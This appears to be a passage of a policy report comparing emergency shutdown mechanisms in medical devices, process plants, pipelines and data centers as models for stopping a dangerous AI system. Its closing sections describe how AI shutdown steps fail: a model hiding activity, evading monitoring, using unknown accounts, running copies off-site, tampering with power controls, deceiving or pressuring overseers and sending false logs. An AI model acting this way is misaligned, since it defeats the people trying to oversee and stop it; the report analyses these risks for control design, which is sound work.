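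In some of these pacemakers, the battery's internal resistance rose so high that communicating with outside equipment could trigger a permanent switch to Safety Mode, a limited fallback mode that could not properly regulate the heart's rhythm. By the first recall in December 2024, two patients who depended on their pacemakers had died, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA and Boston Scientific issue urgent alert about pacemaker failures*. By March 18, 2026, the company had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem, according to FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*.

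In August 2025 Boston Scientific released an update that turns off the pacemaker's longer-range wireless link if the battery gets too weak to support it safely. The update did not block every wireless wake-up signal, and a nearby magnet could make it turn off the link unnecessarily, so the company released a second update in March 2026 to fix these faults. In both updates, the designers chose to give up remote access when the battery is weak to keep the heart beating properly.

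### Remote access as a danger

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since March 2023, applies to medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Manufacturers must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, along with a list of the device's software components. They must also provide security updates, and do so as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. The section does not require a way to disable a device remotely.

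FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains these duties and adds nonbinding recommendations, several of which conflict with a remote stop. The FDA treats availability, meaning that the device keeps working when people need it, as a security objective. It recommends that devices withstand network outages and that manufacturers specify how well each part can work alone during a long loss of communication. A dead-man's switch would instead shut the device down when communication is lost.

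Where an unauthenticated command could cause harm, the FDA recommends that the device also require a physical action, such as pressing a switch. On a ventilator, this would block harmful commands from a remote attacker, but it would also prevent a regulator from shutting the machine down remotely.

In August 2017 the FDA announced a security update for pacemakers made by Abbott, formerly St. Jude Medical, in a notice reprinted in BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017). A nearby attacker could bypass a pacemaker's authentication and send it commands, or drain its battery by repeatedly waking its radio, according to ICS-CERT's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), a US government security advisory. The attacker would have needed considerable skill but could have used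 commercially available equipment, according to an FDA statement quoted by The Washington Times (2017).

Installing the update was also risky. In earlier updates, 0.161% of devices had reloaded their old software, 0.023% had lost their settings and 0.003% had stopped working completely. At those rates, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would have left about 750 with their old software, 107 without their settings and 14 not working at all.

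Patients therefore had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. During that time the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute, according to ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found*. For patients who depended on their pacemakers, Abbott's medical advisers suggested that doctors consider doing the update only where staff could provide temporary pacing and replace the device.

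Abbott (2019) later reported complications in 0.050% of updated pacemakers. Many of these complications were discomfort from the backup settings. The figures are for software updates rather than stops, but they are relevant to remote commands because they show that even an authorized command delivered in a clinic sometimes goes wrong.

### Recalls and orders to stop use

The FDA's nearest equivalent to a shutdown order is its recall power. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies*, if there is a "reasonable probability" that a device would cause serious harm or death, the government must order the manufacturer or another seller to stop distributing it immediately and to tell hospitals and health professionals to stop using it. As with the NRC's order to Peach Bottom, the order can come before anyone is hurt. The company can have a hearing within 10 days, after which the government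 can extend the order to a full recall.

The order takes effect only when hospital staff read the notice, find the device and take it out of use.

Even a full recall order cannot cover devices that individual patients have, so patients do not have to give up their pacemakers. It also cannot cover devices in hospitals if the government determines that removing them would be a greater health risk than leaving them in use. In either case, the government must still arrange for the people at risk to be told about the danger.

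The FDA rarely orders device recalls. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, counted 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all of them voluntary. The FDA has ordered only four since it gained the power in 1990, and none since 1992. This may be because companies would rather recall a product themselves than wait for an order.

Officials have more trouble confirming that a recall has worked. FDA staff told GAO that they often lack the time to review companies' progress reports or to check in person whether hospitals have acted, so a hospital that missed the notice could still be using the device. Of the 350 recalls in the most serious class, the FDA had closed only 98 by the time of the audit, and those took an average of 632 business days, or about two and a half years.

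## Emergency shutdown of industrial plants and pipelines

Refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms rely mainly on automatic shutdown systems. Long-distance pipelines depend more on operators, who monitor pressure and close valves from a distant control room. Since 2022, US rules have required many new pipelines to have valves that operators can close within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. None of the American AI bills sets a comparable time limit.

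### How a safety instrumented system works

Two international standards govern most of the automatic systems. IEC 61508, which defines the SIL bands, mainly concerns equipment manufacturers. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries, including the companies that run the plants.

Suppose a compressor feeds gas into a steel vessel. An ordinary controller keeps the pressure steady, but if it fails, the vessel could burst. A safety instrumented system that guards against this has three parts:

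- sensors, in this case pressure transmitters on the vessel;
- a logic solver, usually a specialized controller, which compares the readings with a limit and decides whether to trip;
- a final element, in this case a valve in the feed line, together with the actuator that moves it.

The valve usually has the fail-safe arrangement described earlier, in which compressed air in the actuator holds it open against a spring. An electric current keeps a small solenoid valve shut, which traps the air. If the logic solver cuts the current to trip the system, or a wire breaks, the air escapes and the spring closes the valve.

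The required reliability depends on the hazard. Suppose the ordinary controls would let the pressure exceed its safe limit once in ten years, and the company will accept a burst vessel once in 5,000 years. The safety system can then fail in at most one of every 500 emergencies. This is a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.002, which falls within safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

IEC 61511 calls for the safety system to be separate from the ordinary controls, because a control failure is a common cause of rising pressure and the failed controller can't be relied on to correct it. Engineers who want the two systems to share a sensor or a valve have to show that the safety function would still be reliable enough.

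The standard also requires that operators have a way, such as a button, to trip the final elements without going through the logic solver, unless the plant's written safety requirements specify otherwise. The process must then stay stopped until someone resets the system. The written requirements must include a response time for each safety function. While technicians bypass a function for testing or repair, the plant needs some other protection.

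### Why valves are the weak point

The final element is usually the least reliable part of a shutdown system. In the 61508 Association's calculation for a pressure-protection function, the valves contributed by far the most to the probability of failure, followed by the sensors with roughly a fifth of the total. These shares vary by design.

Valves are the least reliable part of a shutdown system, partly because their faults are harder to detect than faults in the electronics. A safety controller continually checks its own memory and circuits, and it can compare readings from three pressure sensors to see if one has drifted. A shutdown valve may stand open for a year in dirty or corrosive fluid, with no sign of whether it can still move. Large valves are also expensive, so plants install few spares.

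In Westinghouse's nuclear trip systems, the largest contributor to failure was instead a pair of electronic cards. Those reactors have dozens of control rod clusters that fall under their own weight, so the final element limits reliability less. Engineers therefore have to find the weakest part separately for each kind of system.

### Testing a valve without closing it

Closing a valve completely is the best way to test it, but this usually interrupts production, so many plants do it only during maintenance shutdowns, which may be years apart. In between, they can use partial-stroke testing, in which the actuator moves the valve perhaps 10% or 20% of the way and back while the process keeps running. This can reveal a valve that has seized or a solenoid that no longer releases the actuator's air, but it can't show that the valve would close fully or seal properly.

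Let θ be the share of dangerous faults that a partial stroke finds, Tₚ the time between partial strokes and T the time between full tests. The average probability of failure is then

PFD ≈ θ × λTₚ/2 + (1 − θ) × λT/2

The table applies this to the single valve from the earlier example, with λ at 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the assumption that partial-stroke tests detect 60% of dangerous faults.

| Tests | PFD | Failures |
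|---|---|---|
| Full closure every year | 0.0088 | 1 in 114 demands |
| Full closure every year, partial stroke every month | 0.0039 | 1 in 254 |
| Full closure every two years, partial stroke every month | 0.0074 | 1 in 134 |
| Full closure every five years, partial stroke every month | 0.018 | 1 in 56 |
| Partial stroke every year, no full closure in 20 years | 0.075 | 1 in 13 |

With monthly partial strokes, a plant can halve the number of full closures and still have a slightly more reliable valve than before. But partial strokes can't replace full tests, because the faults they miss accumulate if nobody ever closes the valve fully. Even with one full test a year, the monthly strokes would have to find about 97% of dangerous faults for the valve to reach SIL 3.

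### San Bruno: 95 minutes to stop the gas

At about 6:11 p.m. on September 9, 2010, a 30-inch gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) burst in a residential part of San Bruno, California. The gas ignited almost at once, and the fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The pipe failed at a defective weld dating from 1956, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011).

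Gas was reaching the break from both north and south, so PG&E had to close a valve on each side. The nearest two valves were about 1.5 miles apart, and workers had to turn them by hand. The table combines times from NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) with the time of PG&E's confirmation from PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2022), the notice announcing the later valve rule.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
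| 6:11 | The pipe bursts |
| About 6:18 | One control room operator knows which pipeline has broken, by that operator's later account |
| 6:30 | The same operator has narrowed the break to a 12-mile stretch |
| 6:35 | Two mechanics report to a nearby yard on their own initiative |
| 6:55 | Another operator still thinks a smaller, local gas line has broken |
| 7:06 | The mechanics decide to leave the yard and close the valves |
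| 7:25 | PG&E confirms that the pipeline has failed |
| 7:29 | The control room closes remote valves at Martin Station |
| 7:30 | The mechanics close the southern valve |
| 7:46 | The mechanics close the northern valve |

More than half of the 95 minutes had passed before the mechanics set out. The pipeline had few, unevenly spaced pressure sensors and no software to detect a break from their readings. The NTSB also found that PG&E had no clear command structure for such an emergency. The mechanics never received official orders to go, and might have left later if they had waited for them.

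A PG&E manager told investigators that remote-control valves could have saved about an hour. That seems optimistic unless the company had also decided sooner to shut off the gas. The control room could already have reduced the flow by closing remote valves at Martin Station, but it did not do so until 7:29, when a supervisor who had joined the mechanics asked it to. If it had also been able to close remote valves on both sides of the break then, the gas would have stopped only 17 minutes earlier than it did.

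An automatic valve closes without an operator's decision. The pressure at Martin Station fell from 386 to 200 pounds per square inch within three minutes of the rupture. The NTSB calculated that this drop would have tripped an automatic valve on the downstream side, and probably one on the upstream side. Pipeline companies had worried that ordinary pressure swings would trip such valves and cut off customers. Newer valves learn a line's normal swings and alert the control room when they reach the trip point, so that an operator can override a false alarm, but the override relies on the kind of human judgment that failed at San Bruno.

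A 2006 internal PG&E memorandum had argued that most of the damage from a rupture happens in the first 30 seconds, so automatic or remote valves would have "little or no effect" on safety. No valve could have prevented the initial blast, but the memorandum was badly wrong about the fire. The burning gas from the south acted like a blowtorch, keeping firefighters out and destroying buildings that might have sheltered people in a shorter fire.

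Regulators had let PG&E decide whether to install automatic or remote valves. The NTSB had recommended standards for rapid pipeline shutdown as early as 1971, and in 1995 it asked for faster action on such valves in cities. The government responded in 2004 by requiring operators to analyze whether the valves were worthwhile. The San Bruno explosion showed that this requirement could achieve little when a company had an incentive to decide against the valves.

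Enbridge was slower than PG&E that year, taking 18 hours to respond to a break in an oil pipeline in Michigan, according to PHMSA's *Valve Rule Fact Sheet*. Its control room staff misread the alarms and restarted the pumps twice during that time.

### The 2022 valve rule

Congress passed a law in 2011 ordering a rule that would require emergency shutoff valves on new pipelines. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal pipeline regulator, did not publish the rule until April 2022. The National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024) explains that operators no longer decide from their own risk analysis whether a new pipeline needs these valves. They must instead meet a performance standard set by the rule.

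The rule covers new or entirely replaced onshore pipelines at least six inches in diameter that carry natural gas over long distances, or that carry hazardous liquids or carbon dioxide. It exempts gas lines in thinly populated areas if a rupture would endanger only people within about 150 feet. Operators must install automatic or remote-control valves, called rupture-mitigation valves, or an equivalent. A hand-operated valve can qualify if staff can reach and close it in time.

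On gas lines, valves may be at most eight miles apart in the most densely built areas, 15 miles in suburbs and similar places, and 20 miles elsewhere, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. Closing them doesn't end a fire immediately, because the gas between them still escapes. A 15-mile stretch of pipe like San Bruno's, at the pressure measured that evening, would hold about 10 million cubic feet, more than a fifth of what escaped in the accident. As with rocket termination, the time limit applies to the shutdown action, but the danger lasts somewhat longer.

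An operator must close the valves "as soon as practicable but within 30 minutes of rupture identification". Identification follows an earlier stage, the "notification of potential rupture", which normally includes any unexplained pressure loss of more than 10% within 15 minutes. The San Bruno rupture would have met that test within about three minutes. But the 30 minutes run from identification, not notification, and the rule sets no limit in minutes on the time between the two.

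Counting the time limit from when the company identifies the rupture is a serious weakness. If 7:25, when PG&E confirmed the failure, counted as the time of identification, the company closed the last valve 21 minutes later, comfortably within the limit. An inspector could argue that PG&E had enough information much sooner, since one of its operators knew of the break by about 6:18. That argument would probably succeed, but it would have been unnecessary if the limit were counted from the first large pressure drop.

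**Confirmation and loss of power.** Operators must be able to monitor a remote valve's position (open, closed or in between) and the pressure on both sides of it, so that they can independently confirm that a stop has worked. Remote communications need backup power. The rule does not require a valve to close when it loses power or its signal, so it does not demand fail-safe design in the strict sense. One reason may be that a false stop can also be dangerous, for example if it cuts off a town's heating in winter. An operator may leave a valve open beyond 30 minutes if it has consulted local emergency services and shown PHMSA in advance that closing the valve would harm public safety.

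**Existing pipelines.** The rule leaves out pipelines built before it took effect, so a line like the one in San Bruno would be exempt until its owner replaced it. The NTSB objected to this while PHMSA was drafting the rule, according to the National Academies. The academies' *Assessing the Need for New Regulatory Standards* nevertheless advises against a general requirement for older lines, because the costs and benefits vary so much from place to place. It recommends better risk models and closer checks on how operators use them. That is reasonable for pipe with nobody nearby, but in a city it leaves the decision with companies that have an incentive to avoid the expense.

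### Tests and drills

Operators must inspect and partly operate every transmission valve they might need in an emergency at least once a year, with no more than 15 months between inspections, according to the official text on eCFR. For each new remote-control valve, they must also check that the control room's displays match the valve, sensors and communications equipment in the field. They must test and reset the trip pressure of each automatic valve every year. A separate rule requires yearly tests of every remote shutdown device at compressor stations, which push gas along the line.

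The partial operation is a partial-stroke test, and the maintenance section never requires operators to close a valve completely. If an operator did only the minimum for 20 years, a valve would fail on about one of every 13 demands (the last row of the earlier table). Isolating a rupture takes two valves, so about one attempt in seven would leave at least one of them open. These figures use a failure rate from the process industries and are probably too pessimistic, because maintenance work often closes valves fully. If a valve sticks, the operator can also try the next one along, but the fire would then last longer.

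Hand-operated substitutes have to pass a more realistic test. Every year, each field unit must pick one at random and run a drill that simulates the worst conditions for that location. Staff must complete the whole response within 30 minutes, but they need to close the valve only a quarter of the way. If the drill fails, the operator has seven days to arrange another way of shutting off the line and 12 months to fix the problem. The same deadlines apply when a valve is found to be broken.

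A random drill under bad conditions is a very good test because it covers people and travel time as well as equipment. It is odd that the valve-maintenance section does not require one for remote-control valves. The remote-control valves at Martin Station evidently worked, and the delay came from the people in charge of them. After the accident, the NTSB recommended that PG&E hold regular drills of its whole emergency procedure.

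### The rule after litigation

Two industry groups, GPA Midstream and the American Petroleum Institute, challenged the rule in court, but only as it applied to gathering pipelines, which collect raw gas or oil from wells. They argued that PHMSA had not disclosed the economic basis for regulating those lines when it proposed the rule, according to Justia's *GPA Midstream Association v. DOT* (2023). In May 2023 a federal appeals court struck down the rule for gathering lines and left the rest in force, the Yale Journal on Regulation reports. PHMSA (2024) then amended the regulations to match.

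The main requirements still stand, but the agency has proposed loosening two related deadlines. One of them gives operators 14 days after putting a new pipeline into service to get its emergency valves working. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026), proposed in April, would extend that to 90 days. Gas companies had complained that bad weather and the work of connecting valves to control room software made 14 days too short, but operators can already request an extension if they show that 14 days isn't feasible. PHMSA estimates that the change would save operators a total of $20,877 a year, which is very little given that a new pipeline could run for up to 76 more days without a working emergency valve. The agency had apparently not adopted the proposal by early December.

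A companion notice in PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* series would reduce required valve inspections on hazardous liquid pipelines from twice a year to once, which would roughly double the average chance that a valve has a hidden fault.

The rule also depends on inspection. PHMSA has about 200 inspectors and relies on more than 400 state inspectors, according to the National Academies. In 2025 it opened 112 enforcement cases, the fewest on record and about half its average over the previous two decades, according to *As nearly 4,000 miles of new gas pipelines roll across Texas*, an Oil & Gas Watch article based on an environmental group's report. The count covers all pipeline rules, so it does not show whether operators are neglecting their valves.

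### Deepwater Horizon: the emergency disabled the stop

A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on top of an oil well. In deep water it sits on the seabed, and the rig's crew operates it from the surface. The last resort is the blind shear ram, a pair of hydraulic blades that cut through the drill pipe and seal the well.

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well, which the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling in about 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosions and fire killed 11 crew members, and the blind shear ram did not seal the well. A forensic examination by the Norwegian firm Det Norske Veritas found that off-center drill pipe had kept the ram's blades from closing fully, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Government releases DNV's findings on Deepwater Horizon BOP*.

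The crew had already misinterpreted a series of pressure tests. At about 9:10 p.m. they began sending fluid overboard by a route that bypassed an important flow meter, and investigators found no evidence that anyone was watching the other meters, according to gCaptain's *CSB Animation Details Deepwater Horizon Blowout*. The ram's controls also had two wiring errors and two failed backup batteries, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB reports unrecognized pipe buckling added to Macondo oil spill*.

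Despite those faults, the ram probably activated on the night of the accident, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), though other investigations had concluded that it closed days later. The CSB believes that the pipe buckled within the first minutes of the blowout, while the crew was trying to regain control. A long pipe can bow sideways when the pressure inside it is much higher than the pressure outside. Buckling left part of this pipe outside the reach of the ram's blades, so they cut it only partway.

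The Hart Energy column *CSB Applies New Term to Explain Macondo Drillpipe Buckling* disputes this explanation and suggests that the uncontrolled flow simply pushed the pipe upward into the preventer. The disagreement matters for designing new preventers, but in both accounts the blowout itself moved the pipe to where the blades could not cut it.

The blades at Macondo could cut the pipe only if it was between them, and during the emergency it bent out of position. A routine test with the pipe centered could have succeeded. Better sensors or a third set of controls would not have helped once the pipe had bent, because every command operated the same pair of blades. A command given before the pipe buckled might have worked, but the crew had a few minutes at most to give it. An inspection could have found the water that blocked the control rods at Browns Ferry, because it was there before anyone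 tried to stop the reactor, but at Macondo there was probably nothing to find until the blowout began.

Designers can address this by working out how an emergency will change the conditions around the final element, then testing the element under those conditions. Federal offshore drilling rules issued in 2016 took a similar approach, requiring a mechanism to position the whole pipe between the shear blades.

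### Attacks on the safety system

In the 2017 Triton incident, attackers reached the safety controllers of an industrial plant. The usual reliability calculations do not apply to deliberate attacks. Engineers can estimate the rate of random faults from records, and two redundant channels rarely fail in the same week, but an attacker can disable both at once and choose the worst moment to do it.

The standards had begun to address the problem before Triton. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment of the safety system and the devices connected to it. The plant's owner must identify the threats, estimate how likely they are to succeed and what harm they could do, and decide what further protection is needed. The system must then be designed to withstand those risks. IEC 61508 more narrowly calls for an analysis of security threats if malicious or unauthorized action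 is reasonably foreseeable.

Engineers usually turn to IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, for the details. Following these standards, they divide the plant's network into zones, restrict the connections between them, and set a target security level for each zone. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with large resources. These levels are numbered like SILs, but unlike SILs they do not correspond to probabilities of failure.

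The simplest protection is to keep the safety system off other networks, which also fits the separation preferred under IEC 61511. A remote shutdown mechanism can't be fully isolated, because the command has to come from elsewhere. PHMSA acknowledges in its fact sheet that a remote valve may be infeasible where an operator cannot reliably establish communications and security at the site. The operator can then propose an alternative, such as a valve that staff close by hand.

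## Cutting electrical power to a data center

AI chips stop when they lose electricity, so cutting their power could halt a dangerous system. But disconnecting a data center from the grid usually does not stop its computers, because the owner has installed backup batteries and generators. To stop them, someone has to cut the power inside the building, where the switches belong to the data center's operator.

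### From the substation to the chip

A large data center takes its power from a high-voltage line through a substation, where the utility can open a breaker from its control room. If it does, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over almost instantly. The *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the power grid, describes three common types. Some data centers have central battery units of 2 to 5 megawatts each. Others put a small battery unit in every rack of servers. The third type uses a spinning flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts.

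The batteries only have to last until the generators are running. The generators can then carry the load for as long as they have fuel.

| Switch | Who controls it | What happens when it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Utility breaker | The utility, sometimes on the grid operator's instruction | The computers keep running on batteries, then on generators |
| Generator breaker | The data center's operator | If the grid is also off, the computers stop when the batteries run down |
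| UPS output breaker | The data center's operator | The computers behind it stop at once, unless a second supply feeds them |
| Emergency power-off button | Anyone in the room, including firefighters | Every computer in the room stops at once |
| Rack switch | The operator, or the company renting the rack | One rack or server stops |

The emergency power-off button is a data center's closest equivalent to the red button on a machine tool. An optional part of the US National Electrical Code requires a computer room to have a control near the exit that disconnects its equipment, including the batteries. Operators can omit the button if they follow stricter wiring rules instead. Some operators prefer to omit it, because an accidental press shuts down everything in the room. The button also covers only one room, and someone has to be there to press it.

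Operators can switch off many racks remotely through power strips with outlets that accept commands over a network. But the commands depend on the data center's own network and software, which an AI system running there might be able to tamper with.

A training cluster is safe when powered off. Its chips don't keep generating heat after shutdown as a nuclear reactor does, so the cooling can stop soon after the computing does. A power cut erases the chips' working memory, but the last checkpoint survives on disk.

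Redundant power sources make a data center harder to shut down, because its computers keep running until every source is cut. A nuclear reactor, by comparison, stops if either of two breakers opens. If the 824 megawatts of computing equipment at Abilene drew power through 2-megawatt UPS units, a complete shutdown would require opening about 412 breakers. The trip breakers in Westinghouse reactors once failed about four times per thousand demands. At that rate, the chance that all 412 would open is 19%. At the reactors' later rate of 0.29 failures per thousand, it is 89%.

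Opening a single breaker would probably halt an entire training job until the scheduler restarted it on other machines. Inference would continue on any machines that still had power.

### Virginia: the load left the grid and the computers kept running

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. The line's automatic controls tried three times from each end to restore it, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power. The utility had not disconnected anyone, and NERC found that the data centers' own protective equipment had done all the switching.

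Many of the data centers had controls that count voltage dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, these controls switch the building to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

This was an accidental test of a grid cutoff, and it completely failed to stop the computers. A load 1.5 times that of Abilene's computing equipment ran for hours without grid power.

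The event also shows how officials could mistakenly confirm a shutdown. From the grid's side, a data center that has switched to its generators looks the same as one that has stopped. To confirm a shutdown, officials would need a meter between the backup supply and the computers.

Another 1,500 megawatts or so of demand disconnected from the same area's grid on February 17, 2025, according to PJM, which operates the grid there and in all or part of a dozen other states. On July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure disabled a power line in Northern Virginia, and data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage on the grid, which caused about 1,100 megawatts more to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, its largest loss of this kind.

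PJM brought its grid back within limits in nine minutes, which is mildly reassuring about a deliberate cutoff. Cutting off one campus the size of Abilene would cause less than a quarter of that loss. But Texas has a smaller grid with few links to its neighbors, so the same loss would disturb it more.

Data centers leave the grid readily because their owners prefer switching to backup power over risking an interruption. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, a power engineer at Amazon writing in a personal capacity, explains that "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything". A fail-safe design would shut the computers down when the power fails, but data centers are designed to keep them running.

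Regulators now want data centers to stay connected through brief dips. On July 16, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit the first mandatory standards for large computing sites by December 31. PJM expects the requirements on staying connected to follow in 2027. Those requirements would make accidental disconnections rarer, but a data center would still switch to its generators if the utility actually cut off its power.

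### Strasbourg: three hours to isolate a burning building

Shortly before 1 a.m. on March 10, 2021, a fire broke out at the French company OVHcloud's data-center site in Strasbourg. Firefighters found electric arcs more than a meter long near the door of a power room. The building had no general cutoff switch, and according to the fire service's report, it took about three hours to cut the power. The fire destroyed one of the site's four data centers and damaged another, but nobody was hurt.

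Cutting the power took three hours, even though everyone involved wanted it off and firefighters had arrived. A government trying to cut off an unwilling operator would face the same equipment with less help. PG&E took about half as long to stop the gas at San Bruno. Both shutdowns were slow because nobody had installed a quick shutoff.

### Texas SB 6: a cutoff duty for grid emergencies

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which took effect on June 20, 2025, requires the means to disconnect new data centers, but its purpose is to keep the grid stable. In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri left millions of Texas households without power and killed at least 246 people, while some industrial sites kept power, according to Inside Climate News. Legislators wanted large users to lose power before homes did. The law's three main provisions on reducing demand apply to the grid run by the Electric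 Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which covers most of the state.

**Forced disconnection.** Before connecting a customer at transmission voltage, the utility must develop a protocol and install any equipment needed to cut the customer's load during "firm load shed", when ERCOT is short of power and orders utilities to cut customers off. The provision covers customers connected after December 31, 2025, except critical industrial and natural gas facilities. It has no minimum size, although news reports often give a threshold of 75 megawatts. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, a law firm's summary, also describes it as covering all noncritical loads at that voltage. Part of the Abilene campus was running before the cutoff date and is probably exempt.

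**Backup generation.** A new site above the 75-megawatt threshold must tell its utility about any backup generators that can supply at least half its demand. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, it can have the utility order the site to reduce its load or switch to those generators. At Abilene's ratio of power to computing, 75 megawatts is enough for about 93,000 H100-equivalent chips.

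**Paid reductions.** ERCOT must also set up a service that pays sites of at least 75 megawatts to use less power in an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

The choice in the second provision works for the grid, which gets the same relief either way, but it would make the order useless for stopping an AI system because the operator could run diesel generators and keep computing. The first provision doesn't forbid this either. The legal trigger is equally unsuitable, because all three provisions depend on a shortage of electricity. Without a shortage, ERCOT would have no grounds under SB 6 to disconnect a data center running a dangerous model.

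The most specific duty so far applies to large data centers that share a grid connection with an existing power plant. A July 2026 order by the Public Utility Commission of Texas requires them to be able to stop drawing power, without compensation, within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction from ERCOT, according to the law firm White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. Unlike the 30-minute limit for pipelines, this one starts when the instruction is given, a time both sides can record.

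The order concerned a proposed 260-megawatt AI data center that Crusoe was developing with Google beside a wind farm in the Texas Panhandle. Crusoe and its partners argued that an earlier data center at the same wind farm already had to cut 265.5 megawatts, so applying the full requirement to the second would count the same generation twice. The commission rejected this argument because, if only one of the two data centers stopped, the other could use the wind farm's output and none of it would reach the grid.

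Crusoe also objected that shutting down within 30 minutes would damage servers and lose data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk that the company had accepted in return for a faster connection, but agreed that ERCOT should give an hour's notice "when practicable". The worry about data seems exaggerated for training, since saving a checkpoint as large as the one on Lablup's cluster within 30 minutes requires a write speed of about 0.7 gigabytes per second, which a single fast drive can handle. The risk to hardware is harder to judge, but operators routinely shut servers down for maintenance, and half an hour is enough for an orderly stop.

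The conditions attach to the equipment and bind any future owner. Crusoe had transferred the project to a separate company while the case was pending, and an AI shutdown duty that applied only to a named developer could lapse after such a transfer.

Texas was still filling in the rest of its rules in late 2026:

- In July, the commission voted 5 to 0 to require large computing sites to keep operating through grid disturbances. Technology companies said this could cost them billions of dollars, according to Webb (2026), in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*.
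- In August, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data-center connections for an audit, which ERCOT aimed to finish by December, according to Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*. The audit asks about funding, power, water, community relations and ownership, but apparently not about what the computers will do.
- On September 18, the commission adopted its standards for connecting large users, having dropped a nonrefundable fee and relaxed some deadlines, as DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reported.

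SB 6 does not require utilities to test the disconnection equipment. Regular tests would cost little compared with those in the industries described earlier, particularly at sites where the training run can be saved first.

### Clusters that slow down on request

Operators can also reduce a cluster's power use through software. In May 2025, the startup Emerald AI ran a trial with Oracle, Nvidia and local utilities on 256 chips in a commercial data center in Phoenix. Its software sorted the jobs by how much delay each could tolerate, then slowed or paused the flexible ones when it received a signal that the grid was under strain. This cut the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours while keeping the jobs within their agreed performance limits.

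In 2024, Google reduced the power its machine-learning work drew during three grid events in Nebraska. In August 2025, it announced agreements to do the same for utilities in Indiana and Tennessee. That October, Nvidia, Emerald AI and others announced a 96-megawatt data center in Manassas, Virginia, designed to adjust its demand in this way.

A 25% cut would slow a training run but not stop it. The trial was also tiny, since Abilene has the computing power of thousands of such clusters. Still, these arrangements create a working channel from an outside organization to the software that controls the load, which an AI shutdown rule would need. Utilities would use the channel every time the grid was short of power, so it would be tested far more often than an emergency-only switch.

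Data centers also have a financial incentive to be flexible about their power use. Power Magazine reports that federal regulators have told six grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large users, including options for those willing to cut their demand. Savalia argues that such flexibility is now the fastest way for a data center to get power. But the arrangement depends on the data center operator's software and cooperation, so it would not work against an operator who refused to stop or a model that had taken over the software.

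### The Brown paper on pulling the plug

The most detailed study of a power cutoff for AI is an October 2026 paper from Brown University. In it, Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses to an out-of-control system and put cutting the electricity last, because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Who acts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
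| 2. Disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network companies and the site's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested |
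| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

They see early signs of trouble with the first two steps, because AI agents in tests may be able to evade monitoring and have used accounts their operators did not know about.

Officials would reach the last step only if the earlier ones had failed, whether because the developer won't act, because it can't, because the system has turned the developer's own monitoring and credentials against it, or because nobody can agree quickly enough that control has been lost. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause all of these by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. If six steps each worked nine times in ten and their failures were independent, all six would fail together once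 in a million emergencies, but that figure doesn't apply when one adversary can attack several steps at once.

The paper's main example is a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for hacking work and runs it in rented data center space. Over several weeks, the model breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospital systems and utilities, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends its owner false logs. The original developer cannot switch off the adapted version because it has no control over it.

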